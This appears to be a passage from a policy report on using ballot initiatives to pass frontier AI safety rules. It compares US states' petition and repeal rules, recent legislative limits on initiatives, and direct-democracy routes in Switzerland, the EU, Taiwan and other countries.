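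Sundlee works for the Sightline Institute, which supports Alaska's system, and presents the result as an endorsement of it. It may have been, but on the same day Massachusetts voters kept their party primaries. In both states, people preferred the system they already had. That preference makes it harder for AI safety donors to pass a measure, but if one passed, it would also make it harder for an AI company to repeal the law at the ballot.

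### Why the Fairness Project won and Unite America lost

Voters can easily imagine the benefits of a higher wage, or of health insurance for a relative who has none. Hall told Politico that Medicaid's appeal grows as more people are on it or know someone who is. Voters don't know anyone whose life a nonpartisan primary has improved, because its benefits, if they come, are better candidates and calmer politics some years later.

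Most proposals for frontier AI resemble the primary reforms more than the wage laws. They change a procedure, their benefit is the absence of a disaster, and rich donors would promote them to people who had not asked for them. A frontier AI measure might do better than primary reform if voters were frightened enough of AI, but the campaign would have to connect an audit or a shutdown power to something people already feared.

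Outside money by itself doesn't seem to decide these votes. It paid for most of the Nebraska Medicaid campaign, which won, and most of the Massachusetts cannabis repeal campaign, which lost by 50 points. The Fairness Project doesn't disclose all its donors, and critics regularly attack it for that. Voters seem to forgive this when the measure offers them something and local people are asking for it. Denver's pandemic fund had neither advantage, so the discussion was mostly about who was paying.

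The Fairness Project's success rate also depends a good deal on which campaigns it chose to run. The Center for Work & Democracy at Arizona State University studied 15 years of state initiatives and found that measures redistributing wealth from the rich were the most popular. Even these can lose, as Proposition 40 did, but the group was campaigning for unusually popular policies. It also avoided states where it was unlikely to win. By the end of 2022, Florida and Wyoming were the only states left where voters could still adopt Medicaid expansion by initiative. Advocates told KFF Health News that high costs and other hurdles made winning there almost impossible, and Hall questioned whether a ballot measure was an effective strategy in either state. Campaigns there would probably have lowered the group's success rate.

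Unite America also picked its campaigns partly for their chances of winning, so careful selection does not guarantee success. But AI safety donors who are set on California because of the companies there might not be able to select at all. If early polling there was weak, they would have to be willing to move to a less important state or drop the idea.

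## Choosing a US state, and how legislatures restrict or undo initiatives

California is the obvious state for a frontier AI initiative because most of the companies are there, but running one there is very expensive. Donors could start somewhere cheaper, as the campaigners for Medicaid expansion did. In many cheaper states, however, legislators can repeal a voter-approved law as easily as any other. Legislatures have also been trying to make initiatives harder to pass, so the rules may change during a campaign.

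### What to look for in a state

Twenty-one states let citizens propose ordinary laws, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislative alteration*. Florida citizens can propose only constitutional amendments, so any detailed AI rules they proposed would have to go into the state constitution and would need 60 percent of the vote.

Petition rules determine how much a campaign must spend before it can start persuading voters. The number of signatures matters most, but some states also specify where they must come from. Missouri requires signatures from 5 percent of the voters in each of two thirds of its congressional districts for an ordinary law, and 8 percent for a constitutional amendment, according to the Missouri Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Measures*. Missouri has eight districts, so a campaign must qualify in six of them and can't collect all its signatures in the two big cities.

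Massachusetts and Ohio use indirect initiatives, which give AI companies extra months to lobby legislators, though legislators might also enact the measure and spare the sponsors a campaign. If the Massachusetts legislature does not act, a majority of the initiative's sponsors can amend the text without collecting signatures again, as long as they don't materially change its substance. This could be useful for AI measures because sponsors could correct a definition that had gone out of date since they filed.

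Advertising usually costs less in less populous states. Donors would also need a poll in each state they were considering, because state opinion may differ a good deal from national opinion. Public opinion in Ohio and Maine looks promising because of local votes on data centers, though neither state has tested a rule about AI models.

The remaining criteria are how well a state protects voter-approved laws from its legislature, and whether its law can reach the companies at all.

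### How a state can bind a company based elsewhere

A state can regulate companies based elsewhere by setting conditions on what they sell to its residents. California's Proposition 12 did this with farm animals. Iowa's pig farmers don't answer to California's voters, but their pork has to meet California's standards if anyone is to sell it there. An AI initiative could work the same way. It would define a covered act, such as offering a frontier model to people in the state, and require an independent audit before any company did so. It would then set a penalty for companies that went ahead without one. (Federal courts limit how far a state may burden trade with other states, so the wording matters.)

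A company facing such a law could comply everywhere, make a separate version for that state, or stop selling there. A separate version is fairly easy for rules about how a chatbot treats children, because the company can change the chatbot's behaviour based on the user's location. It makes much less sense for an audit of a model's dangerous capabilities, because the company serves much the same model to everyone. Californians would also learn about the model they use from an audit required by Michigan. A small state could therefore get information that benefits the whole country.

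Small states have much less power to impose expensive rules. Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year in Colorado. It would probably pay $20 million for audits to stay in the state, but it would leave rather than cancel a new model that it expected to earn billions elsewhere. Leaving might also help the company politically, since Coloradans who lost a popular product might blame the initiative. Companies would find it far harder to give up California, which is a much bigger market.

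A rule about sales also doesn't cover a model that a company never sells. The November 2026 report to Governor Newsom recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement. A developer could pursue this for months with a model that only its own staff used. Colorado would have no sale to regulate, while California could regulate the developer's conduct because the staff work there. The developer might move the work out of California, but moving hundreds of researchers is harder than blocking customers in one state.

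Many states would suit an initiative on audits, incident reports or children's products, but California is by far the best choice for limits on training or internal use because so many of the developers are there.

### Comparing eight states

The table shows how easily legislators in eight states could change an AI law that voters passed as an initiative statute. It uses Ballotpedia's summaries of state law. For comparison, the last column assumes the law passed in November 2028, when California holds its next regular statewide general election.

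| State | What legislators need to change an initiative statute | Earliest repeal by a simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| California | Voters' approval, unless the measure allows changes | Not possible unless the measure allows it |
| Arizona | Three quarters of each chamber, and only to further the measure's purpose; otherwise voters' approval | Not possible |
| Michigan | Three quarters of each chamber | Not possible |
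| Washington | Two thirds of each chamber for two years, then a simple majority | Late 2030 |
| Colorado | Simple majority | Next session |
| Maine | Simple majority | Next session |
| Massachusetts | Simple majority, but legislators must fund the law unless they repeal it | Next session |
| Ohio | Simple majority | Next session |

California's advantages over other states are that an initiative passed there would bind most of the leading AI developers in their home state, and that AI companies could not undo it by persuading half the legislature. The main drawbacks of starting there are the cost of a campaign and the risk that a well-publicised defeat would weaken the legislators now drafting AI bills.

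Starting in a cheaper state would let donors spend $10 million rather than $100 million to find out whether voters will support a frontier AI measure at all. A law in one state could also serve as a model for others, as the early Medicaid votes did.

But a cheap state could become expensive, because AI companies would know that a first win was meant to set a precedent and might spend more than the state alone would justify. In 2026, two groups alone spent more than $3.4 million on a North Dakota ballot fight over an abstract question about the state's constitution, and most of that money came from a Washington, D.C., organisation. If AI companies spent $30 million in Maine, donors would lose the main benefit of campaigning there.

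If an initiative passed in Colorado, Maine, Massachusetts or Ohio, companies could also lobby for its repeal the following year. This would be inexpensive because they would have to persuade a few dozen legislators instead of millions of voters. Donors would have to budget for defending the law as well as passing it.

Michigan and Arizona therefore look like better places for a trial than Colorado or Maine, if polling there is good. Washington's protection lasts only two years, but that is a long time in AI, and Congress or other states might have acted by then. Nebraska is also worth considering because its legislators need a two-thirds vote to change an initiative, and the Medicaid campaign there was cheap.

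City measures would be cheaper still, and a campaign could use them to test arguments. But they would have little effect on how companies train models, and they can be undone after they pass. The council in Washington, D.C., can repeal or alter laws that residents pass by initiative. It has done so four times in the last three decades, according to Ballotpedia, and one of those laws limited how long council members could serve.

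### New limits on petitioning

Florida's House Bill 1205, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed on May 2, 2025, changed the petition rules while several campaigns were already collecting signatures. The League of Women Voters' *Florida Decides Healthcare v. Byrd* lists its main provisions:

- circulators must return signed petitions within 10 days, where they previously had 30;
- they must be US citizens and Florida residents, and must register again with the state;
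- voters must write an identification number on the petition;
- people who make mistakes face heavy fines or criminal penalties.

The law also limits how many petitions an ordinary voter can collect, and breaking that limit is a felony, according to the Free Speech Center's *Appeals court upholds Fla. law barring noncitizens from gathering voter petitions*.

Campaigns had until February 1, 2026, to submit 880,000 valid signatures. WLRN (2025) reported that Smart & Safe Florida, the group trying again to legalise marijuana, dismissed hundreds of out-of-state workers. The group later fell short of the signature requirement. The new rules may not be the only reason, but losing trained workers in the middle of a petition drive would hurt any campaign.

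WUSF (2025) reported that DeSantis asked for the restrictions after the 2024 votes on abortion rights and marijuana. Both measures failed because neither reached the required 60 percent. So even a losing campaign can provoke new restrictions if it comes close enough to winning to alarm elected officials.

The campaign for Medicaid expansion in Florida sued two days after DeSantis signed the law, and other groups joined the case. That July, Judge Mark Walker blocked the citizenship and residency rules. A federal appeals court let them take effect again in September while the case continued. Walker's trial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Final Order on Merits* (2026), quoted one of the officials being sued as saying that the legislature's recent changes appeared to "kill the ability to bring citizen initiative petitions to the ballot." But federal courts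 can hear a challenge only from someone the law is harming or is about to harm, and several of the challengers could not show this.

Right to Clean Water, for example, argued that the new law had forced it to stop collecting signatures. Walker held that the group could not challenge the rules for future petition drives, because the 2026 cycle was over and it had no definite plans for 2028. The group's coordinator had testified that those plans were "[h]ighly contingent on this case." Smart & Safe failed on most of its claims for the same reason, but it could still contest possible fines for petitions it had delivered late.

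A group that waits for the courts to remove a restriction before committing to another petition drive may lose the right to challenge the restriction. Donors who expect to sue would first need to approve a definite plan for the next election and accept that they might spend money under the rules they were challenging. The Medicaid campaign in Florida filed its appeal brief in August 2026, so that dispute isn't over.

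Arkansas and Oklahoma also made it harder to qualify a measure in 2025 (Sabino, 2025, *Under this August Measure*). Federal judge Timothy Brooks found parts of Arkansas's laws on collecting signatures unconstitutional (Lenora, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Arkansas laws restricting ballot initiative process*). Idaho's highest court had earlier struck down a 2021 law that required signatures from more legislative districts. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is critical of such restrictions, says that voters or courts have rejected most of them. However, a court can strike down a restriction too late to help the campaign it affected.

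These restrictions hurt rich sponsors least. Walker noted that even before HB 1205, a Florida initiative had little chance unless its sponsor could pay for a massive statewide campaign. Shorter deadlines and registration rules make campaigns rely more on paid professionals than on volunteers. AI safety donors could probably afford to comply, but their campaign would then look even more like the bought campaigns that legislators complain about.

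### Votes on making initiatives harder to pass

Other proposals would change the voting rules. In 2026, legislators in Missouri, North Dakota and South Dakota asked voters to make their state constitutions harder to amend, and all three proposals failed.

Missouri's Amendment 4, the most extreme proposal, would have required citizen-initiated constitutional amendments to win a majority in each of the state's eight congressional districts. If turnout were equal across districts, an amendment could have failed with nearly 94 percent support statewide, because opponents would need just over half of the votes in only one district. Sabino reports that no other state has such a rule.

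Sabino also calculated that all five initiatives approved in Missouri since 2020 would have failed under the new rule, because each lost in the state's two most conservative districts. This slightly overstates the effect, because the official ballot wording applied the rule only to constitutional amendments, and one of the five, on the minimum wage and paid sick leave, was an ordinary law.

The legislature's version of Amendment 4 also included a ban on donations from "foreign adversaries", and its summary described this ban at length before mentioning the new majority rule. Critics call such popular additions "ballot candy". Voters still rejected the amendment on August 4, with 19.7 percent in favor (Winger 2026, *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*).

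North and South Dakota voted on a milder proposal, which would have required constitutional amendments to win 60 percent of the vote. North Dakotans rejected it in November by about 56 to 44 percent, according to KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution* (2026), and South Dakotans rejected it by 58 to 42. South Dakota's legislators had now lost three such votes in eight years, according to Heidelberger's *Voters Nix Two Legislative Attacks on Direct Democracy* (2026), a blog post by an opponent of the change.

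A 60 percent threshold would have affected North Dakota and South Dakota differently. Most of North Dakota's recent amendments had passed with more than 60 percent of the vote. In South Dakota, no ballot measure of any kind had reached 60 percent in the previous five years (DeCock, 2026, *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*). AI safety donors' first win is likely to be narrow, so a 60 percent rule could rule out a constitutional amendment.

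Unsure voters tend to vote no, which must have helped defeat all three proposals. But in June, 66.4 percent of North Dakota voters approved a rule that limits each constitutional amendment to one subject, the Minot Daily News' *ND voters approve 'single subject' rule* (2026) reported. Voters seem willing to accept a modest procedural rule but not one that lets a minority block the majority.

Even a modest restriction, such as a single-subject rule, can cause trouble for an AI measure. According to KFGO's *Questions remain on new single-subject rule for amendments* (2026), North Dakota's secretary of state decides whether an amendment has one subject or several. A measure that combined audits, a shutdown power and protections for children could count as one subject or three, and its sponsors would depend on an elected official to agree that it has only one.

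### Why legislators want limits

DeSantis's allies defend HB 1205 as a way to prevent signature fraud. The Republican Party of Florida's *RPOF Applauds Eleventh Circuit’s Stay of District Court’s Erroneous Injunction* describes the new rules as election integrity reforms. Paid circulators do have a reason to cheat if they earn more for more signatures, and registration would make cheats easier to find. It is less clear how banning circulators from other states prevents fraud, or why volunteers should have a third as much time to return their petitions.

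In North Dakota, Governor Kelly Armstrong said that the constitution was too easy to change, pointed to well-funded out-of-state groups, and worried about amendments that commit the state to spending. The largest opponent of the 60 percent threshold was an out-of-state group, the Fairness Project in Washington, D.C., which contributed more than $1.9 million. A fund aligned with Armstrong spent more than $1.5 million in favour. Robin Weisz, who sponsored the proposal, blamed its defeat partly on deceptive advertising.

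Ed Lewis, the sponsor of Missouri's Amendment 4, wanted changes to the state constitution to have "broad geographic support." He argued that recent initiatives had been partisan, and that liberal districts could also use the amendment to block conservative initiatives. Amendments proposed by legislators would have been exempt because, Lewis said, they already go through "rigorous vetting" in public hearings.

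Opponents replied that this was a double standard. Amendment 4 itself needed only a simple statewide majority, an easier test than the one it would impose. In North Dakota, opponents objected that a 60 percent threshold would let 40 percent of voters plus one block a measure.

Legislators have a fair point about hearings, at least for a subject as technical as AI. They are also right that outside money pays for many initiatives. If people who made their fortunes in San Francisco funded a campaign for AI safety rules in Arizona or Michigan, legislators could cite it as a clear example.

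The complaint about crowded constitutions is weaker, because legislators helped cause the crowding. If they repeal ordinary laws that voters have passed, the next sponsors will put their policies in the constitution, where legislators can't repeal them by ordinary legislation. A legislature that wanted a shorter constitution could promise to leave initiative statutes alone.

Most of the recent limits come from Republican legislatures, but the motive isn't unique to one party. When Democrats controlled Missouri's legislature in the 1980s, they also tried to change the petition process, a former Republican senator told KCUR (2025). Florida created its initiative process in the 1960s partly because Democrats held so much power there, according to an expert witness in the HB 1205 case. California's Democrats placed their own amendment about vote requirements for initiatives on the 2026 ballot,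 then withdrew it in a deal with an anti-tax group, Ballotpedia reported. AI safety donors in California could also face new restrictions if they passed an initiative the legislature disliked.

### Repeal after the vote

Missouri's paid sick leave law lasted only a few months. Voters approved it in November 2024, along with a $15 minimum wage, by 58 to 42 percent. The following spring, legislators repealed the sick leave and ended the minimum wage's inflation adjustments. They needed only a simple majority because the initiative had not amended the constitution.

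By April 2024, legislators had changed about one in five of the initiatives that voters passed from 2010 through 2023, according to Ballotpedia. That was 30 of 152, which included 149 state laws and three Washington, D.C., ordinances. Ballotpedia counted any amendment or repeal, so some of the 30 may have been corrections that the sponsors welcomed. Hurford and Schukraft counted only changes that supporters opposed, and found a rate of about one in nine. Either way, most voter-approved laws survived, including many in states where legislators could have repealed them by a simple majority.

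An AI law might be at greater risk than the average one. AI companies would have the money and motive to keep lobbying, and they could ask for many small changes to a complicated law. Popularity would not be much protection, since legislators repealed the sick leave law even though it was easy to understand and had 58 percent support.

Constitutional amendments are safer, because legislators everywhere need voters' approval to change them. But legislators can ask voters again in a different way. In 2018, Missourians voted for an initiative on fair redistricting that also limited lobbyists' gifts to legislators. Two years later, legislators put a repeal of the redistricting rules on the ballot in a package that also reaffirmed the ban on gifts, and voters narrowly approved it. Benjamin Singer, who had worked on the original measure, told Sabino that the package was designed to mislead. Opponents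 of an AI amendment could try something similar, perhaps by weakening its audits in a measure mostly about protecting children.

Legislators can also refuse to pay for a policy that they can't repeal. Missouri's voters put Medicaid expansion in their constitution in August 2020. The legislature did not fund the expansion in its 2021 session, and Governor Mike Parson withdrew the state's request to the federal government to expand the programme. Legislators could also refuse to fund an inspection office created by an AI measure, unless developers' fees went directly to the office.

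South Dakota's legislators tried a third way to weaken a Medicaid expansion that voters had passed in 2022. In November 2026, they asked voters to tie the expansion to federal funding, and voters refused (Wetsch, 2026, *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass*).

### Arizona's Voter Protection Act and Missouri's new rule

In 1998, Arizona voters passed the Voter Protection Act, a constitutional amendment that bars legislators from repealing an initiative without voters' approval. Legislators can amend an initiative only if the change "furthers the purpose" of the measure and three quarters of each chamber vote for it.

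This would suit an AI law fairly well. If a required safety test became outdated, legislators could replace it with a better one if most members of both parties agreed. If they tried to exempt the largest developers, someone could sue and argue that the change did not further the law's purpose. The weakness is that judges would have to decide what that purpose was, so a campaign would want to state it clearly in the text.

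In 2022 Arizona's legislators asked voters to loosen the protection by letting the legislature amend or repeal a whole initiative if the Arizona or US Supreme Court found any part of it unconstitutional or illegal. This would have been a serious threat to an AI law, because companies would certainly challenge it in court, and a ruling against one clause would have exposed the rest to amendment or repeal. Voters rejected the proposal by 64 to 36 percent.

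Arizona offsets this advantage with strict petition rules. Campaigns must print petition sheets precisely and may not use a copy machine, according to The Copper Courier. The state's highest court upheld a ruling that threw out enough signatures to keep one initiative off the ballot. Since 2021, the state has also had to tell voters on the ballot that legislators will have trouble changing an initiative. The notice is accurate, but it gives voters a reason to hesitate about rules for a fast-moving technology.

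With a single vote, Missouri went from having no protection for voter-approved laws to having more than Arizona. After the sick leave repeal, Respect Missouri Voters collected more than 350,000 signatures for Amendment 6, roughly twice what it needed. Under the amendment, any change to a voter-approved law needs 80 percent of both chambers and then another statewide vote. The amendment also covers laws that voters passed before 2026, so the $15 minimum wage is now much safer.

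Secretary of State Denny Hoskins tried to keep Amendment 6 off the ballot, relying on the attorney general's opinion that it was unconstitutional. The Missouri Supreme Court unanimously overruled him on September 3, two months before the election (Keller, 2026, *Missouri voters will decide limits on lawmakers rewriting ballot measures*). The judges held that it was too early to decide most of the objections because they were about what might happen if the amendment passed. The sponsors lost a month because they held back their advertising until the ruling, but voters still approved the amendment (Cunningham and White, 2026, *Missouri approves Amendment 6, boosting direct democracy*).

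An initiative can also be protected by barring the legislature from proposing changes to it, as North Dakota's 2022 initiative on term limits did. Legislators proposed changes anyway, and in June 2026 the state's supreme court took their measure off the ballot. Campaigners in Nebraska wanted to raise their state's two-thirds requirement to four fifths, and officials were still checking their signatures in July 2026.

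Missouri's rule is probably too strict for an AI law. Republicans won 111 of the 163 seats in the state's House in 2024, but 80 percent of the House is 131 members, so even a majority that large would need 20 votes from the other party. Voters might pass an AI measure requiring a particular safety test, and developers might learn a year later how to train their models to pass it. Replacing the test would then require the approval of 131 representatives, 28 of the 34 senators and a majority of voters.

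## Initiatives outside the United States

Donors could also fund campaigns in other countries. A few countries let citizens force a national vote, though in some the vote can only cancel a law passed by parliament. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in the countries discussed here, so these countries would have to regulate developers through their sales, local staff or suppliers. Switzerland offers the most direct route, and campaigners there are already collecting signatures for an initiative that covers AI.

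### How Swiss votes work

Sponsors of a Swiss popular initiative have 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures, a little under 2 percent of the electorate. California requires a larger share and allows a third of the time. Some Swiss petition drives still fail. Swissinfo reported that the sponsors of an initiative on national sovereignty ran out of time in April 2025. According to Lercher's *Plötzlich fehlen 5000 Unterschriften*, an initiative on genetically modified food fell about 5,000 signatures short at the official recount in 2026, and its sponsors announced a criminal complaint over missing signatures.

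Winning the vote is harder. A popular initiative can only change the constitution, and it needs a majority of voters nationwide and in most of the 26 cantons (six of which each count as half). DW puts the success rate at around one in ten, compared with about one in three for initiatives that reach California's ballot. The closest precedent for an AI measure is probably the Responsible Business Initiative, which would have made Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. It won 50.7 percent of the vote in 2020 but failed because it did not win a majority of the cantons.

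In Switzerland, the government and parliament can answer an initiative with a counterproposal, but only parliament can put one to voters. If both texts are on the same ballot, voters may approve both and answer a separate question about which they prefer if both pass. California, where opponents can use countermeasures, has no such question.

Parliament can also respond with an ordinary law, which gives the sponsors a reason to withdraw. The entrepreneur Guido Fluri sponsored an initiative to provide 500 million francs for people whom the authorities had forced into foster homes, institutions or farm labour as children. In 2016, Parliament offered 300 million, and Fluri withdrew the initiative.

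A Swiss initiative that passes usually still needs parliament to write a law to carry it out. In 2014 voters narrowly approved quotas on immigration, but the law that parliament passed two years later contained no quotas. Swiss courts can't set aside a federal law for conflicting with the constitution, so the sponsors could not sue. This is a serious drawback for AI safety donors who want to control the text. The process is also slow. Campaigners against factory farming handed in their signatures in 2019 and did not get a vote until 2022.

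Swiss citizens can challenge a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Voters then keep or reject the law by a simple national majority, with no majority of cantons required. An organised group can easily collect enough signatures. *Referendum gegen neue AKWs kommt laut Bündnis zustande* (Huber, 2026) reports that opponents of new nuclear plants collected more than 125,000 in 2026.

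Referendums of this kind have already shaped Swiss digital policy. In 2021, 64 percent of voters rejected a law that would have let private companies issue electronic identities. Parliament wrote a new version with the state as the issuer, opponents forced another vote, and 50.4 percent of voters approved the law in September 2025. AI companies' allies could use the same procedure against safety rules. The Swiss government said in 2025 that it would draft legislation on AI, and a business association could easily collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a vote on the resulting law.

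### The Internet Initiative

Fluri's foundation and a broad alliance launched the Internet Initiative in March 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users* describes it as an attempt to hold large technology companies to account. The official text, Internet-Initiative's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum»* (2026), would add an article to the constitution that covers communication platforms, search engines and companies that generate content with AI. These companies would have to:

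- protect people from violations of their fundamental rights;
- prevent the spread of content that contains sexualised violence, or that incites or glorifies violence;
- limit the risk of manipulation of democratic decisions, for example through disinformation;
- protect the population from cybercrime.

They would also have to examine complaints free of charge, act on them and report publicly on what they had done.

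The initiative is mostly about social media, although *Druck auf Bundesrat wächst* (Conzett, 2026) presents it as a response to the harms of both social media and AI. Its duty on cybercrime is the most relevant to frontier models, because the strongest of them can break into company networks. Parliament could interpret this duty as requiring safeguards against misuse, or even tests before release. But the initiative doesn't mention audits, training or loss of control, and it probably wouldn't cover a model that a company used only internally.

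The sponsors have until September 3, 2027, to collect signatures. If the later stages take as long as they did for the factory farming initiative, the vote will come in about 2030, and parliament will still have to write the law. The 18 members of the initiative's committee can also withdraw it by majority vote, so it may end in a bargain like Fluri's earlier one.

A second initiative, "For the digital security of Switzerland", has until December 2, 2027. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss people's initiative calls for digital security*, it would require the federal government to ensure effective digital security and better protect personal data. This requirement is vague enough to cover AI, but it puts no specific duty on AI developers.

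The Swiss government has shown some interest in severe AI risks. In November 2026 it rejected a parliamentary motion for international rules on these risks but partly shared the motion's aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Geneva will host an AI summit in June 2027. Swiss people who want frontier AI rules might therefore achieve more by lobbying the government, or by joining the Internet Initiative's alliance and trying to influence the law that follows, than by starting their own initiative with a one in ten chance of success.

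### Factory farming and Zurich's aid budget

Sentience Politics, a small Swiss animal advocacy group, forced the 2022 vote on factory farming. Peter writes in *Abolishing factory farming in Switzerland* that the initiative would have written minimum standards into the constitution, including regular outdoor access for cows, pigs and chickens, and given farmers up to 25 years to comply. *Switzerland fails to ban factory farming* reports that only 37.1 percent voted yes, on a turnout of 52.3 percent. Basel-Stadt, a city canton, was the only canton in favour.

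The Swiss government's official page on the vote, *Factory Farming Initiative*, describes Swiss animal protection law as already among the strictest in the world. Officials anywhere that already has some AI rules could make the same argument against an initiative to add more.

According to Sentience Politics' *Key Learnings 2022*, the text of the defeated initiative was legally sound, but opponents criticized individual demands. The group had included as many demands as possible because an initiative costs so much to launch, and it now wonders whether a shorter list would have won more support. It also launched the initiative alone, against opponents with far more money, and thinks any future attempt would need a much larger budget and team.

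The Swiss campaign still did much better than Sonoma County's Measure J, which got about 15 percent. Sentience Politics' *Sonoma County's Measure J* stresses that both campaigns were heavily outspent, so money doesn't explain the difference. The 25-year transition may have helped, and most Swiss voters were not voting on a neighbour's farm. Sentience Politics counts over 1,000 media articles and more than a million yes votes as gains, which may help a later campaign but did not change the rules for any farm.

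A much smaller campaign in Zurich succeeded. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Switzerland, launched a city initiative to increase spending on development aid and direct it to effective programmes. The foundation and the city council then worked out a counterproposal that kept the initiative's main points, and 70 percent of voters approved it in November 2019. According to *EAF's ballot initiative doubled Zurich's development aid* (Vollmer, 2020), the city's aid budget was to rise from about $3 million to about $8 million a year, and the city would aim to base its allocation on effectiveness research.

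Vollmer estimates that the Zurich campaign cost $25,000 in money and $190,000 in opportunity costs, and that the extra aid was worth $20 million to $160 million in present value. Even the lowest estimate works out to about $93 of aid per dollar of cost. If only one such campaign in ten succeeded, the expected return would still be about $9 per dollar. But Zurich's aid budget threatened no industry, and the city council had helped write the text. An AI safety measure with real costs for developers would have neither advantage. The Zurich campaign is better evidence for negotiating early with officials who are open to the idea.

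### The European Citizens' Initiative

European Union citizens can't vote on EU laws, but they can petition the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one. At least seven citizens living in seven EU countries must register the request, according to The Brussels Times' *European Citizens' Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices*. They then have a year to collect a million valid signatures, including a minimum number from each of at least seven countries. If they succeed, the Commission must reply, but it may refuse to propose the law. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, describes the procedure as a way to set the agenda.

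Most European citizens' initiatives don't succeed. The European Commission had registered 136 by October 2026, and its reply that year to one about video games was its 14th to a successful initiative, according to its news page. Some attract few signatures, such as one in defence of agriculture that collected 4,432, according to citizens-initiative.eu's *ONGOING ECIs*.

End the Cage Age, which asked for an end to cages on farms, was among the most successful European Citizens' Initiatives. It gathered 1,397,113 signatures, according to the European Commission's *End the Cage Age*. In June 2021 the Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban covering every animal in the initiative. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) calls this the only initiative whose demands the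 Commission has clearly promised to meet in full.

The Commission missed its deadline, and in February 2024 it told the organisers that it still intended to act but gave no new date. They sued the following month. In July 2026, while the case was pending, the Commission said it would propose new rules for hens and broiler chickens by the end of the year and for pigs by mid-2027. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) notes that these plans leave out ducks and rabbits. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would give egg producers a 12-year transition.

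The organisers won their main claim on November 25, 2026. The General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission broke EU law by failing to set a new timeline after the first one expired (*European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'*, 2026). According to Apelblat's *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), the organisers had also asked to see the Commission's file after reports of lobbying by agricultural interests, but the court rejected that request. The Commission can still appeal.

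The judgment does not require a ban on cages. The Commission must publish a timeline only as long as it intends to act, so it could presumably end that duty by dropping the plan. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy also worries that the Commission will now avoid giving dates in its replies. If the leaked draft becomes law, some European hens could still be in cages 22 years after the Commission registered the initiative, compared with the 13 years Californians waited.

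An initiative on AI is now registered too, but it has little to do with frontier safety. Its organisers want the EU to secure the ".IA" internet domain for "high-trust digital spaces" and to create test environments for ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens push for sovereign AI governance with proposed ".IA" digital domain* (2026). A proposal on the Commission's discussion forum for possible initiatives is closer to safety donors' aims, but nobody has registered it. *Artificial Intelligence Responsibility act* (ECI Forum User, 2025) suggests a legal cap on recursive learning by the most powerful AI and a pollution tax on data centers.

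### Taiwan, Italy, Slovenia, Latvia and Uruguay

The constitutions and referendum laws of these five countries allow very different things.

| Country | What citizens can put to a vote | Signatures | What a win requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The principle of a new law, or the repeal of a law | 1.5% of the electorate | More yes than no votes, with yes votes from 25% of the electorate |
| Italy | The repeal of all or part of a law | 500,000 | A majority, on a turnout above 50% |
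| Slovenia | The rejection of a law that parliament has just passed | 40,000 | A majority against the law, equal to at least 20% of the electorate |
| Latvia | A complete bill, if parliament does not adopt it unchanged | 10% of the electorate | A majority, on at least half the turnout of the last parliamentary election |
| Uruguay | A constitutional amendment | 10% of the electorate | A majority, with yes votes from at least 35% of the electorate |

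Taiwanese voters could approve the principle that frontier models need independent audits, but the government would then draft the bill and the legislature could change it. The threshold for passing is also high. In August 2025, about 74 percent of voters supported restarting a nuclear plant, but the proposal failed because too few people voted.

Italians could use a referendum to remove parts of the AI law that their parliament passed in 2025, but they could add a duty only by deleting words from a law so that the remaining text imposed it. Opponents can also defeat a referendum by not voting, and five Italian referendums failed in June 2025 because turnout was only about 30 percent. Slovenians can use a referendum only to block a new law, so they could not create AI rules that way.

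Latvia's procedure most resembles an American indirect initiative, but EU law probably leaves little room to use it to regulate AI. According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act explicitly allows it. A Latvian law requiring audits of frontier models would be open to challenge on that ground. Uruguay is outside the EU, but its citizens would have to put AI rules in the constitution, where technical standards would be hard to update.

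### Foreign money

Swiss law would limit American funding of a campaign there. Under the Political Rights Act, a campaign that spends more than 50,000 francs on a federal vote may not accept anonymous donations or foreign money, except from Swiss citizens living abroad. It must also name anyone who gives more than 15,000 francs. Paying people to collect signatures is still legal because the upper house of parliament declined to ban it in September 2026 (Kleinschmidt, 2026, *Sammeln von Unterschriften gegen Geld bleibt zulässig*).

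A Swiss campaign would need Swiss donors, perhaps including people who work in the Zurich offices of AI companies. Taiwan's Referendum Act also bars campaign offices from taking foreign donations. The EU relies on disclosure for European Citizens' Initiatives, whose organisers must report every sponsor who gives more than €500. Even where foreign money is legal, opponents would criticise a campaign for taking it, as they did with out-of-state money in Denver.

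### Which votes could bind a frontier developer

Switzerland and Uruguay could regulate companies that sell to their residents, and so could Latvia if EU law allowed it. But Switzerland has about a quarter of California's population, and the other two are much smaller, so a developer could stop selling there, as it could in a small US state. Switzerland has somewhat more power than its size suggests, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers in Zurich and a Swiss law could regulate their work. But Swiss voters would know that the companies could move those jobs.

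Taiwan could in theory do far more. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a law that set safety conditions on chip exports could reach nearly every frontier developer. But Taiwanese voters would probably refuse to risk their most important industry for a benefit shared with the whole world.

A European Citizens' Initiative can only ask the European Commission to propose a law, but the EU regulates a market that developers would find very hard to leave. If the Commission proposed rules and the EU adopted them, they could affect frontier developers more than a binding vote in Switzerland would. Donors would first need a million signatures, and they could not count on the Commission to keep a promise on time, since it missed its own deadline after the End the Cage Age initiative.

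## Drafting a statute that can keep up with AI

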